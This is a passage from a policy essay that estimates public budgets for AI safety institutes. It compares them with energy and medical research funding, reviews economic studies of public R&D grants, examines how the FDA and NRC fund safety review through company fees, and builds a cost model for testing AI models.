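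Kammen and Nemet combined Schock's framework with the IPCC's emissions scenarios. They calculated that $15 billion to $30 billion a year, five to ten times what the government was then spending, would be enough to hold carbon dioxide at double its pre-industrial level, or about 560 parts per million. Schock and colleagues had arrived at $2 billion to $3 billion for almost the same limit, so the framework's results evidently depend heavily on the assumptions used.

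They also asked whether a government could expand research so quickly, and returned to the question in *U.S. energy research and development* (Nemet and Kammen, 2007). The 2005 article estimates how much the government spent on each of several large federal programmes beyond the usual growth in research budgets. The Apollo programme cost an extra $127 billion over ten years, in 2002 dollars. A tenfold rise in energy research would have cost an extra $105 billion between 2005 and 2015. The comparison is good evidence that the United States could have afforded the plan, but it doesn't show that the research would have been worth the money. The United States funded Apollo to compete with the Soviet Union, not on the basis of a cost-benefit analysis.

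The American Energy Innovation Council, a group of business leaders that included Bill Gates, called in 2010 for the government to spend $16 billion a year on energy research, about $11 billion more than it was spending. The proposed total was near the bottom of Nemet and Kammen's range. The council had expertise but also a commercial interest, since another member, Jeffrey Immelt, ran General Electric, which made wind turbines and power station equipment.

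Five years later, at the Paris climate conference, 20 countries launched Mission Innovation and pledged to double their public spending on clean energy research within five years. Doubling in that time requires growth of about 15 percent a year. Worldwide public spending on low-carbon energy research began to recover in 2017 and reached about $35.5 billion in 2022, but it grew by only about 7 percent a year, according to the IEA's *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets Data Explorer*. Public spending on all energy research was 70 percent higher in 2024 than in 2015, so it had not doubled even after nine years.

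These totals are an imperfect test of the pledge, since they include countries that never made it. The United States also stopped giving the IEA official figures from 2016, so the agency had to estimate them. But the totals suggest that the members as a group increased their spending substantially without doubling it. Even if every country had kept the pledge, their spending would have differed widely, because a government that had been spending almost nothing could double its budget by adding very little.

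The IEA now encourages governments to return to spending 0.1 percent of GDP on energy research. France, Spain and Belgium already spend that much, counting their contributions through the European Union. The IEA has some evidence that more spending would be worthwhile, since the most thorough reviews of long-running American programmes found benefits at least three times their costs. But that is an average return on past research, and the 0.1 percent figure is simply what countries spent in 1980, when they were worried about oil.

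### How politics shaped the ratios

In medicine, too, the ratio of public to private research spending depends a lot on politics. The White House asked Congress to cut NIH's budget by 40.6 percent in fiscal 2026, to $27.9 billion, but Congress raised it by 1 percent. The cut would have reduced NIH's budget to about 18 cents for each dollar that the 16 largest drug companies spent on research in 2025, without any change in the value of medical research.

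Earlier swings in NIH funding were also large. After Congress doubled the agency's budget between 1998 and 2003, rising research costs reduced its purchasing power by 22 percent over the next twelve years. Purchasing power had almost recovered by 2023, but has since slipped to about 10 percent below its 2003 level. Scientific opportunities may have changed over those years, but it is very unlikely that they rose and fell in step with the funding.

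Groups such as United for Medical Research lobby Congress for more NIH money, while PhRMA, the drug industry's lobby, publicizes how much its members spend on research. PhRMA published its figures for 2021 during a fight over whether Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, could negotiate drug prices, which gave it an obvious reason to stress that spending. It has also compared the two budgets directly, telling readers of IPWatchdog, a patent-law website, that the industry's research budget was nearly three times NIH's.

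Public spending on energy research has depended on whether politicians saw a reason to act. In the United States, the recovery owed much to two bipartisan laws, the Energy Act of 2020 and the infrastructure law of 2021. ITIF (2022), a Washington think tank, credited them with making a major expansion possible. If budgets respond to oil prices, wars and elections, no particular year's ratio of public to private spending is the right one for other fields to copy.

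### How well the comparisons fit AI

Drug companies welcome most of the research NIH funds. They can develop and sell drugs that act on a newly discovered target, so public and private research tend to make each other more valuable. Some AI safety research complements private research in the same way, such as work on better methods for getting models to follow instructions.

Other safety work gives companies reasons to sell less or later. An AI institute might find that a new model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and the developer might then have to delay the release or remove a feature. Such testing is much more like a regulator's review of a new drug than an NIH grant, so NIH's budget is a poor guide to what it should cost.

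The $5 billion Genesis Mission is the closest thing to NIH in American AI policy. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that Michael Kratsios announced the money at a hearing where he also said total federal research funding would fall in 2027. A large new budget for AI safety would have to compete within that shrinking total.

Energy is a better comparison because much of the case for public funding there also starts from a harm that is not included in the price. A power company that burns coal does not pay for the climate damage its emissions cause.

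Successful energy research usually ends in a product. Governments paid for early work on lithium-ion batteries in the 1970s, and companies later built a huge industry on them. Once a clean technology is cheap enough, people buy it for their own benefit, and pollution falls without anyone enforcing a rule. A test that detects deception in a model has no comparable market unless customers or regulators insist on it. Public money for such tests may achieve little if nobody can make a company act on the results.

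The timing also differs between energy and AI. Governments funded nearly all the early work on new forms of geothermal energy from the 1970s to the 2010s, and large private investments are only now following. AI institutes have to test models that may be out of date within a year. Some safety research could yield benefits over decades, but evaluation budgets have to keep up with model releases, and the history of energy funding gives little help in setting them.

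Both fields do support the weaker conclusion that large private research budgets have not made public research unnecessary, even in an industry as rich as pharmaceuticals. The wealth of AI labs alone therefore seems a weak reason for governments to leave AI safety to them.

### Budgets that the ratios would imply for AI

The most obvious AI spending to multiply by the ratio is the roughly $46 billion that Anthropic and OpenAI are spending on research computing in 2026. This comparison differs from the one in medicine, where public and private funders both want new treatments, because public funders of AI safety and private funders of AI capability have different aims.

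Comparing public safety research with private safety research would be more consistent. If OpenAI devotes the same 6 percent of its research computing to safety as Anthropic did for a week in July, the two labs' safety computing will cost about $2.8 billion in 2026, though OpenAI's true share could be quite different. Applying the ratio to all AI research, and assuming that governments, like Anthropic, devote 6 percent of their AI research to safety, gives the same results.

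| Precedent | Public money per company dollar | Budget based on all research computing | Budget based on safety computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs, leaving out basic research | 8 cents | $3.9 billion | $230 million |
| NIH and the 16 largest drug companies, 2025 | 30 cents | $14 billion | $820 million |
| Energy, 2024 | 34 cents | $16 billion | $950 million |
| New drugs, with basic research spread over several drugs | 40 cents | $18 billion | $1.1 billion |
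| NIH and PhRMA members, 2013 | 57 cents | $26 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Energy without carmakers, 2024 | 73 cents | $34 billion | $2.0 billion |
| First drug on a new target | 96 cents | $44 billion | $2.7 billion |

The largest budget is about 190 times the smallest, because the choice between the two kinds of AI spending changes the budget by a factor of 17 and the choice of precedent changes it by a factor of 11. Someone who already had a budget in mind could find a respectable ratio to support nearly any figure from a few hundred million dollars to tens of billions.

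All the amounts would be higher if private AI research were counted more fully. Drug companies' research budgets include their scientists' pay, while the $46 billion covers only computing at two labs. However, the energy figures combine the spending of many governments. If the budgets in the table are treated the same way, they are for the whole world, and a single country would owe only part of them.

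Another comparison sets public research on clean energy, which aims to reduce a harm, against research by fossil-fuel companies, which may add to it. Governments put about $43 billion into low-emission technologies in 2024. PetroChina, Sinopec and Saudi Aramco, the three largest research spenders among fossil-fuel companies, together spend an average of about $6 billion a year. Including smaller companies would raise the private total, but public spending could still be larger. Applying such a ratio to AI could make the public budget for safety larger than the labs' entire research budgets, an odd result that comes mainly from how little research oil companies do.

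The shortage of people is also an obstacle to spending the high figures in the table. At IFP's cost per employee, $14 billion a year would pay for 40,000 people. NIH can spend $47.5 billion because universities and hospitals have trained medical researchers for generations. At the same cost per employee, the $230 million at the bottom of the table would pay for about 660 people. That is far more than any AI institute has now, but governments could plausibly recruit that many over several years, especially if some of the money went to universities.

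## Measured effects of public research money

Economists have measured, for several kinds of research, what an additional public dollar achieved and whether companies spent less because of it. The ratios in medicine and energy don't show either effect.

The effects of public research money are hard to measure because agencies try to fund promising work, and some of the patents that follow would have appeared without the money. Economists therefore look for cases where one project received money instead of another for reasons unrelated to how promising they were.

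One method compares applicants just above and just below a funding cutoff. Suppose ten firms apply for grants, officials rank them, and the budget covers two. The two winners probably have better ideas than the other eight, so comparing the two groups would exaggerate the grants' effect. But the second and third firms are likely to be about equally good. Later differences between firms just above and just below the cutoff, averaged over hundreds of competitions, therefore mostly reflect the grant.

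Another method uses a funding shock, a change in research money caused by something other than the research itself. A war, for example, can raise military research spending on aerospace far more than on textiles. If aerospace companies then increase their own research more than textile companies do, the public money is a likely reason.

### Small grants and large ones

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, compared firms ranked near the cutoff for the Energy Department's grants to small companies, which are part of the federal Small Business Innovation Research programme. Firms first compete for about $150,000 to show that an idea works, and the winners can later apply for about $1 million. Officials rank the applicants without knowing how many will win, because a separate office decides that. A typical competition has about ten applicants and one or two winners.

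Winning the small grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. Howell's *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), an earlier version of the study, reports a rise from 10 to 19 percent, most of it within two years. At those rates, the government spends about $1.7 million on small grants for each additional firm that raises venture capital. The chance of earning any revenue rose from 52 to 63 percent.

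The $1 million grants achieved much less. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, in which Howell summarises her own research, reports no measurable effect beyond a small rise in patents. Almost 40 percent of the first-round winners never applied for a $1 million grant, and a disproportionate number of those had already found venture investors, so the grants tended to go to firms without venture funding.

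Scott Wallsten concluded in 2000, using data from the mid-1980s, that the same federal programme displaced private money. Howell found no displacement on average, but saw signs of it among larger firms that win many awards. Her *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019) covers more than 4,500 firms. In that study, the effect of a small grant on patents fell by 20 percent with each award a firm had already won, and was largest for young firms with few patents.

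Frontier labs resemble the repeat winners more than the start-ups. A lab with billions of dollars can pay for any safety project it wants, so a grant is likely to replace money it would have spent anyway. A new testing company or university team may be unable to start without a grant.

Officials' rankings did not predict which firms would succeed, so the grants seem to have worked because firms could spend the money on prototypes. In *The effects of R&D grants*, Santoleri et al. found much the same in a European programme, where firms that received a mark of quality but no money did not improve. Both studies measure commercial success, which is a poor guide to the value of safety research. Their results also apply only to firms near the cutoff, and Howell did not try to estimate how large the programme should be.

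The breadth of a competition's topic can matter as much as its budget. In 2018 the US Air Force began running open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought it needed, alongside its usual competitions on narrow topics such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. Howell and three co-authors found that winning an open competition raised a firm's venture investment, its patenting and the chance that the military would adopt its technology. Winning a narrow competition had no measurable effect on any of these outcomes. Part of the difference arose because the open competitions attracted newer firms, but open awards also had larger effects among firms that had entered both kinds.

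### What the marginal medical grant produced

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) used a funding cutoff to study whole areas of medical research. Committees of scientists score applications to NIH, and each NIH institute funds them in order of score until its money runs out. Azoulay and colleagues looked at the 25 applications on either side of each institute's cutoff, where they expected about half to be funded in every field.

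Some fields get more grants than others by chance. If a field has six applications near the funding cutoff and five are funded instead of three, it gets two extra grants, worth about $3.2 million at the average grant size. Azoulay and colleagues checked whether companies later filed more patents in the fields that got extra grants this way. Their data covered 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific approach and year.

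Another $10 million in NIH funding for a field led to 2.7 more company patents in that field. This figure accounts for companies cutting their own research in response to the funding, because it counts all related company patents, including those that don't cite NIH research. If companies had dropped a project for every one that NIH funded, the total would not have risen.

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 5.3 patents. A simpler method, which compares changes in funding within fields without relying on the windfalls, gives 3.6 patents with much less uncertainty. However, that figure is more likely to include patents that a promising field would have produced without the extra money. Patents also measure what companies produce, not what they spend. Companies could file more patents while cutting their research budgets if public research helped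 them decide what to pursue.

More than half of the additional patents concerned diseases other than the one the money was meant for. Azoulay and colleagues estimate that the patents from $10 million of funding have a stock-market value of about $30 million, which they regard as an upper limit. Most of their estimates based on drug sales are just over $20 million. None of these figures includes the benefit to patients beyond what they pay.

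Azoulay and three co-authors studied a larger funding change in 2025, when the White House was asking Congress to cut NIH by about 40 percent. They used the scores from 1980 to 2007 to identify the grants that a budget 40 percent smaller would have excluded, then looked for links between those grants and 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023, according to Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025). More than half of the drugs were linked to research that the cut would probably have removed, according to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life changing medicines*.

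A connection between grants and drugs is weaker evidence than the effect of a funding windfall, because some of those drugs would have reached patients anyway, through other grants or company research. The result still suggests that reviewers can't reliably rank useless projects last. If low-ranked grants contribute to drugs about as often as high-ranked ones, returns fall slowly as a research budget grows, at least in a field with as many trained scientists as medicine.

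### Benefits to other inventors

Howell's comparison leaves out anyone who built on a winner's work. Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, measured these spillovers for the same kind of Energy Department grant. They relied on the fact that some states automatically add money when a local firm wins a federal grant, so two technologies with equal federal funding can receive different totals depending on where the winners are. For every patent that grant recipients produced, other inventors produced three more. About 60 percent of the spillovers stayed inside the United States, and many were in quite different technologies.

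The National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5* describes an earlier version of the research, which found that aiming at a particular result is expensive. The government spent about $300,000 per additional American patent if any patent loosely related to a grant's topic is counted, but $2.3 million if only close matches are counted. Inventors in other states also produced somewhat fewer patents on the technologies the government had chosen, perhaps because they expected to lose to the subsidised firms.

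An unexpected discovery in another field is a bonus for most public research, but it is less useful to a government that needs a reliable test for whether a model can help make a virus. The $2.3 million figure therefore fits that government's situation better than the $300,000 figure.

### How companies' own spending responds

The most direct estimates of crowding come from military research. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) followed 26 industries in the richer countries over 23 years. It predicted each industry's public research money from national changes in defence research and the industry's usual share of that research, then tested whether companies' own research spending changed the following year.

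Moretti and colleagues found that a 10 percent increase in public research money for an industry led companies to spend about 5 percent more of their own on research. The companies might have spent more anyway to prepare for military orders. The study tested this and found that defence purchases and military pay, which rise in a military buildup but fund no research, did not have the same effect.

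Converting the percentages into dollars gives very different answers in different places. The private money drawn in by one public dollar is

0.518 × (private research spending ÷ public research money),

where 0.518 is the percentage rise in private spending for each 1 percent of extra public money. In the average industry, companies spent nearly 12 times what governments did, so a public dollar drew in about $6. In American aerospace in 2002, private spending was only 1.24 times the public money, and a dollar drew in 64 cents. A separate analysis of 12,500 French firms used a smaller percentage effect and found that each public euro drew in 85 cents of private money, though that estimate is statistically weak.

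The formula does not extend well to AI safety. The two leading labs spend about $2.8 billion a year on computing for safety, 29 times the combined budgets of the American, British and Canadian institutes. At that ratio, the formula predicts that another public dollar would lead the labs to spend $15 more on safety, but nothing in the behaviour of AI companies supports that prediction. The estimates of 64 and 85 cents are safer guides because they come from places where public money was a larger share of the total.

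Those figures apply only to public money that companies received and spent. Moretti and colleagues also studied public research money for universities and government laboratories, and found no significant effect on what companies spent. An AI institute is a government laboratory, so the best starting assumption is that funding one would not change company spending much. This assumption puts c near zero in the formula for the public budget, compared with −0.85 for grants like the French ones.

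A cut in public funding can also change who controls the results. Howell and four co-authors followed researchers at 22 American universities whose federal funding fell. The researchers published less, especially basic and highly cited work, and their chance of founding a high-technology company fell by nearly half. But their chance of being an inventor on a patent doubled, probably because companies replaced some of the federal money and kept the rights to the work they funded. An academic who studies an AI lab's models with the lab's money may face similar limits, even if total spending on the research stays the same.

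### Returns to the whole economy

Studies of single programmes miss benefits that spread widely or arrive late. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, looked for such benefits in the productivity of American business since the Second World War. They read the budget documents, committee reports and newspaper coverage behind 257 large changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies, and excluded 46 that Congress made for short-term economic reasons.

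Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* explains that if Congress raises research spending during recessions, a simple comparison would mix the effects of the research with those of the recession. The space race had little to do with the business cycle, so the research money it brought gives better evidence of what research does.

Productivity barely changed for several years after an increase in civilian research funding, then rose, with the gain becoming clearly measurable after 8 to 15 years. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that a 1 percent rise in the stock of civilian public research eventually raises business output by about 0.06 percent. That stock has averaged 3.9 percent of GDP, so a 1 percent rise costs 0.039 percent of GDP. Dividing 0.06 by 0.039 gives a yearly return of roughly 150 percent, within their published range of 140 to 210 percent.

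Private research spending also rose slightly after increases in civilian funding. It rose more after increases in defence research, but later fell back. Moretti and colleagues measured the response after one year, so part of the private spending they found may have paid for research that companies would otherwise have done later.

These returns are averages over research as different as moon rockets and cancer, and they measure productivity, not harm avoided. They matter for AI safety mainly as an estimate of what the money would otherwise produce. A larger AI safety programme might have to take money from other civilian science. If the average return applies to the research it replaces, each dollar moved would cost the economy about $1.50 a year in the long run, and the safety work would have to be worth more than that to justify the move.

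### When money grows faster than the supply of people

Public money can also go into higher pay for the same number of scientists. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that federal research spending raised scientists' wages, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of the effect of research spending may be 30 to 50 percent too high. On that basis, a programme that appears to add $100 million of research would add between $67 million and $77 million. Companies without federal contracts also have to pay the higher wages, so they do less research.

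An invented example shows how this could work in a small field. The field has 1,000 researchers who each cost $300,000 a year. A government spends $63 million a year on a new institute, other employers' spending stays the same, and every 1 percent rise in pay attracts 1 percent more people. Pay settles at $330,000 and the field grows to 1,100. The institute employs 191 researchers, but 91 of them came from existing employers, so the field gains only 100. Someone who counted the institute's staff would think the government had added almost twice as much research as it did.

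The effect should be smaller over longer periods, because higher pay and more funding attract students. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that increases in civilian research money led to more doctorates in science and engineering and more working researchers. In the French data, public money was associated with much larger increases in research jobs than in research pay. Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues point out in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?* (2025) that most innovation policy subsidises employers and assumes that new scientists will follow. A government could instead pay for scientists' training directly.

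The doubling of NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003 shows another danger, that of raising funding quickly and then stopping. Supporters had asked for a doubling over ten years, but the government did it in five and then held the budget roughly flat in cash terms. Applications kept rising after the budget stopped growing, and a smaller share succeeded. Young scientists who had entered the field during the boom were looking for their first grants just as grants became harder to get.

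Multi-year grants made the stop in budget growth worse. For example, an agency with $100 million a year that awards four-year grants would spend $75 million each year on old grants and $25 million on new ones. The table shows how the money for new grants changes if the budget doubles at different speeds and then stays at $200 million.

| Time taken to double the budget | New grants in the last year of growth | New grants a year later | Fall |
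|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $125 million | $25 million | 80% |
| Five years | $66 million | $42 million | 36% |
| Ten years | $56 million | $44 million | 22% |

When an agency's budget doubles suddenly, its new grants then drop back to their old level, even though the budget is twice as large. If the budget doubled at NIH's actual pace, new grants would fall by more than a third, before adjusting for inflation. An agency can soften the drop by setting aside the full cost of a grant when it makes the award, or by holding back some of the new money in the early years.

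### Hiring and growth in AI safety

AI institutes account for a much smaller share of the demand for AI researchers than the federal programmes Goolsbee studied did for physicists. The British institute's yearly budget is less than 3 percent of what Anthropic alone spent on staff and related costs in 2025, so it can hardly have raised pay across the industry. Low government pay is probably a bigger obstacle at present than any increase in others' pay caused by public hiring.

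Pay could still rise quickly in a narrow speciality. Few people know both how to test a language model and how someone would make a biological weapon, and several governments, labs and charities want to hire them.

The effect on safety research also depends on where the new staff come from. If an institute hires someone from a lab's safety team, the total amount of safety research may not change, though the public gains a tester who doesn't answer to the lab. Hiring from a capability team adds to safety research and slightly slows the lab. Training new researchers adds to the field without taking anyone from another employer, but it takes years.

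For AI institutes, NIH's experience is a stronger reason to avoid stopping suddenly than to grow slowly. If CAISI doubled its budget every year, it would pass IFP's $84 million in just over three years. That is very fast by NIH's standards, but the centre would still be small, and a ten-year delay would be hard to defend when models change within months. Congress could help by setting the budget several years ahead, so that people who leave well-paid jobs or start doctorates can expect the work to continue.

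A long list of applicants would be weak evidence that safety research could absorb much more money, since a team can apply to several funders and some applications are poor. Comparing the teams just below the funding cutoff with those just above it would be more useful. In the medical data, an application's position near the cutoff had no clear relation to what the research later produced. If the same were true in AI safety, funders could lower the cutoff without losing much quality.

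Nobody has published a causal study of this kind for AI safety research, so the size of c for safety grants remains a guess. A funder could start one by keeping its rankings and following the rejected teams as well as the winners. It could count the tests that labs or regulators adopt and the flaws that other researchers confirm, since patents would be a poor measure of results. Even if it chose the winners by lottery, it would need about 240 funded teams and 240 rejected ones to detect an effect as large as the one Howell found on venture capital with the usual statistical confidence. At $150,000 per funded team, the grants would cost $36 million.

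## What safety agencies in other industries cost and who pays

Much of an AI institute's work is closer to inspection than to research. A government can budget for inspection by estimating how many products will arrive and how long each will take to check, which it can't do for research grants. Several American agencies have worked this way for decades, and the companies they oversee pay much of their costs through user fees.

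### Drug review and nuclear oversight

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new drugs companies may sell in the United States. It spent $1.36 billion of company fees and $399 million of public money on drug review in fiscal 2025, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*. The money paid for the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff. Spending averaged about $341,000 per position, close to the $350,000 IFP assumed for the American AI centre.

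The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects reactors and other users of nuclear material. Its budget for fiscal 2026 is $971.5 million, according to *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (NRC, 2026). About $682 million of that goes to power reactors, or $7.2 million for each of the 95 in operation.

| | FDA drug review, fiscal 2025 | NRC, fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
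| Budget | $1.76 billion | $971.5 million |
| Share that companies pay | 77% | 84% |
| Size of the industry | $159.1 billion of research at the 16 largest drug companies | 95 power reactors |
| Cost relative to the industry | 1.1% of research spending | About 2.3% of a reactor's electricity sales |

The nuclear percentage is a rough estimate based on a one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time and sells its power at $40 a megawatt-hour, for revenue of about $315 million a year. At twice that price, the percentage would be half as large.

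The two percentages have different denominators, and the agencies also do different work. Drug companies run and pay for clinical trials, and the FDA mostly examines the results, so the 1.1 percent covers only a small part of the cost of finding out whether a drug is safe. The NRC keeps inspecting a plant for decades after licensing it. AI institutes run many of their own tests, so each test should cost more than an FDA review of company data, but the institutes have far fewer products to examine.

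Anthropic and OpenAI are spending $46 billion on research computing in 2026. Applying the FDA's 1.1 percent to that amount gives about $510 million, while CAISI's $10 million is 0.02 percent of it.

Other agencies leave more of the checking to companies. The Federal Aviation Administration lets approved employees of aircraft makers do much of the certification work, so its budget covers only part of the cost of certifying an aircraft. American carmakers certify their own cars, and the highway safety agency crash-tests a selection of models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, does more of the checking itself. It keeps examiners at the largest banks and charges every bank a fee based mainly on its assets.

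A government could make AI oversight look cheap by copying the aviation or car model, because the labs would pay most of the cost. This model depends on companies honestly reporting what they find. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, congressional investigators faulted the Federal Aviation Administration for delegating too much to Boeing.

### How drug fees set a budget

Drug companies began paying fees to the FDA under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. The fees were to fund more reviewers to clear a backlog of overdue applications, and in return the FDA agreed to meet performance goals, according to its *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act*. The law lasts five years at a time, so the agency and the industry renegotiate the terms before each renewal, and patient groups also take part.

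The negotiators first settle what work the FDA will do and how fast. Under the agreement for fiscal 2023 to 2027, the agency aims to decide 90 percent of priority applications within six months, compared with the usual ten for a standard review. The agreement also funds 352 new posts.

Each year the FDA then calculates how much to collect. For fiscal 2026 it started from a base of $1,434 million, carried over from the year before. FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan* lists what it added:

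- $72 million for inflation;
- $4 million to recruit and keep scientists;
- $5 million for new posts;
- $41 million for other agreed costs.

The total was $1,556 million. The agency can also add money if it forecasts a lasting rise in applications, though it added none for 2026. It must raise fees if its reserves fall below ten weeks of spending, and lower fees if its reserves exceed fourteen weeks.

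The last step is to set fees that raise the total. Companies pay 20 percent of it, or $311 million, when they apply for approval. That takes about 66 full fees at $4.68 million each, though companies pay half for applications that need no clinical data. The other 80 percent comes from a yearly charge on products already approved. In 2026 the charge was $442,213 per product, enough to reach the target with about 2,800 products. Because most of the money comes from existing drugs, a year with few new applications has little effect on the budget.

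The FDA's fees fell for fiscal 2027, to $4.60 million for an application and $416,857 for the yearly charge, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA user fees announced for 2027* (2026) suggests that staff cuts or a recovery in the number of applications may explain the drop. The FDA had also expected its reserves to exceed the fourteen-week limit, partly because it was struggling to fill posts.

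Congress tried to stop drug company fees from replacing public money. The FDA may spend the fees only if it also spends at least as much public money on drug review as it did in fiscal 1997, adjusted for inflation. That minimum was $288 million in 2025, and the agency exceeded it by $111 million.

The rule has protected the amount of public money but not its share of the funding. The FDA spent $148 million of public money on drug review in 1997 and collected $118 million in fees the following year. By 2025 fee income had grown twelvefold, while the minimum public spending the rule requires had not quite doubled. The rule limits crowding out, but it does not stop the agency from becoming dependent on the companies it reviews.

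### Faster reviews and safer drugs

The fees sped up decisions. The median review took 26.6 months before the 1992 law and 9.9 months after 2012, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. Other laws that Congress passed in between also made approval faster.

Faster approval helps patients who need a drug and hurts those who take one that a longer review would have stopped. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimates both effects from data on drug sales, review times and withdrawals. It estimates that the fee law was worth $7 billion to $11 billion to drug companies and $7 billion to $20 billion to patients. The health benefit was equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and the loss was at most 56,000 years. That upper limit attributes to the law all the harm from drugs submitted under it and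 later withdrawn, and assumes that those drugs helped nobody.

Even so, the 56,000 may be far too low. It is based on voluntary reports to the FDA, and most harm from drugs goes unreported. For the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it caused heart attacks, such reports gave a figure of 1,349 deaths. Estimates from the medical records of Californian patients imply at least 38,720 deaths nationwide. If each death took about 16 years of life, Vioxx alone would account for some 627,000 lost years, twice the highest estimate of the fee law's benefit.

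Nobody knows whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. On these numbers, if there was a 22 percent chance that it would have, the expected loss equals the lower estimate of the benefit. If the chance was 49 percent, the loss equals the higher estimate. An FDA official dismissed the death estimates, saying the model behind them relied on too many assumptions. But if they are even roughly right, the harm from one mistaken approval can outweigh the benefit of years of faster approvals, so an average speed-up is a poor measure of a safety agency's performance.

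The danger seems to come more from deadlines than from the fees themselves. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that FDA approvals bunched up just before the deadlines in the fee law. Drugs approved in those last weeks later had more safety alerts, severe warnings and withdrawals. A related study by Carpenter found that such drugs were two to three times as likely to be withdrawn over safety (Harvard News Office, 2008). Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggests that deadlines do the most harm to the final stage of a review, when officials settle the label and the risk management plan.

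Difficult drugs may take longer to review, in which case the drugs approved at the last minute would have been riskier anyway. Carpenter and his co-authors tried to allow for this by comparing similar drugs, but Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed their analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*.

Officials also rush when no law requires it. About a fifth of drug approvals come in a surge before the December holidays, and *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drugs approved in such surges cause more harm. Funding an AI institute from taxes would therefore not protect it from hurried work. Extra staff would help, as would letting testers extend a deadline when they find something worrying.

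### Whether paying companies gain influence

An agency that depends on an industry's money may become reluctant to offend that industry. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, an article on the FDA's handling of a disputed Alzheimer's drug, describes how successive laws requiring drug companies to pay fees to the FDA made the agency and the companies more cooperative with each other. Before each renewal of the fee law, the FDA writes a letter listing what it will do in return for the fees. The latest letter promised new kinds of meetings with companies and more than 200 new staff for the review centres, and the industry praised it.

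BIO (2026), a trade group for biotechnology companies, replies that the fees don't change any safety standard or oblige the FDA to take shortcuts. They add to public money, and part of them pays for tracking the safety of drugs already on sale. BIO's members benefit from fast reviews, so its assurance needs other support. The fee system provides some support, because the FDA pools all the fees and a company owes its fee when it applies, whatever the agency decides, so no company can buy a favourable decision by paying more.

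Companies can influence the agency's priorities. If the negotiators agree on numerical targets for speed but none for catching dangerous drugs, managers have a reason to assign staff to meeting the speed targets. The FDA would also lose three quarters of its drug-review budget if the law were not renewed, which gives the industry some power in the negotiations even if it never threatens to oppose renewal.

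### Near-full cost recovery at the NRC

The NRC gets a larger share of its budget from companies than the FDA does, but Congress sets that budget before the agency works out the fees. By law, fees must cover nearly all of the budget, apart from certain activities such as helping state regulators and preparing for new kinds of reactor. Those activities came to $152.6 million in fiscal 2026, which left $818.8 million for companies to pay. Reactor owners don't negotiate the total every five years, as drug companies do with the FDA, so they have less direct influence over it, though they can lobby Congress.

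The agency first bills for work it does for a particular company, such as reviewing a licence. Its hourly rate is

budget for staff and overheads ÷ (staff doing direct work × hours each spends on it in a year).

In 2026 the NRC's hourly rate was $337, which is $788.9 million divided by about 2.34 million hours of direct work (1,582 × 1,481). Less than half of that money pays the people who do the direct work, and the rest covers managers, support and offices. The NRC expects to collect $188 million in hourly fees. It spreads the remaining $631 million of its fees over everyone it licenses through annual fees, including $5.55 million for each power reactor.

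Full cost recovery protects taxpayers, but it can raise fees when an agency shrinks. The NRC's hourly rate rose by 6 percent because it expected to lose about 121 direct staff, mostly through resignations, while its overheads barely changed. Similarly, when a reactor closes, the others share its fee. To encourage new designs, Congress has cut the rate for developers of advanced reactors to $154 an hour by excluding overheads, which taxpayers now cover.

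The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is also capping what it can bill for some reviews, under a presidential order meant to enforce deadlines. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which generally supports fee reform, told the NRC that caps would not make reviews more efficient. The evidence on drug review deadlines also raises the worry that caps will give reviewers a financial reason to stop when a difficult case reaches its cap.

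### Costing an AI institute from its tasks

Before deciding who should pay for an AI institute, a government needs a figure to collect. The cost of testing is

models × risk areas × (staff cost per test + computing per test).

Suppose five developers each release four important models a year, and the institute runs 100 tests by checking all 20 models for five dangers: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, loss of human control, and safeguards that are easy to defeat. If four people spend six weeks on each test, it takes about half a year of one person's work. At $350,000 a year per employee, including support and premises, the staff cost of each test is about $175,000.

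Suppose a test has 500 tasks, the model attempts each one ten times, and each attempt costs $20 in computing. Computing then adds $100,000 per test, which brings the total to $275,000 per test, or $27.5 million for all 100.

The institute also needs people to build the tests and replace them when they become too easy for newer models. Twelve people for each danger, plus $1 million a year for outside specialists, would cost $5.2 million per danger, or $26 million altogether. A research arm of 80 people, each using $150,000 of computing, would add $40 million, bringing the total to about $94 million a year and the staff to 190.

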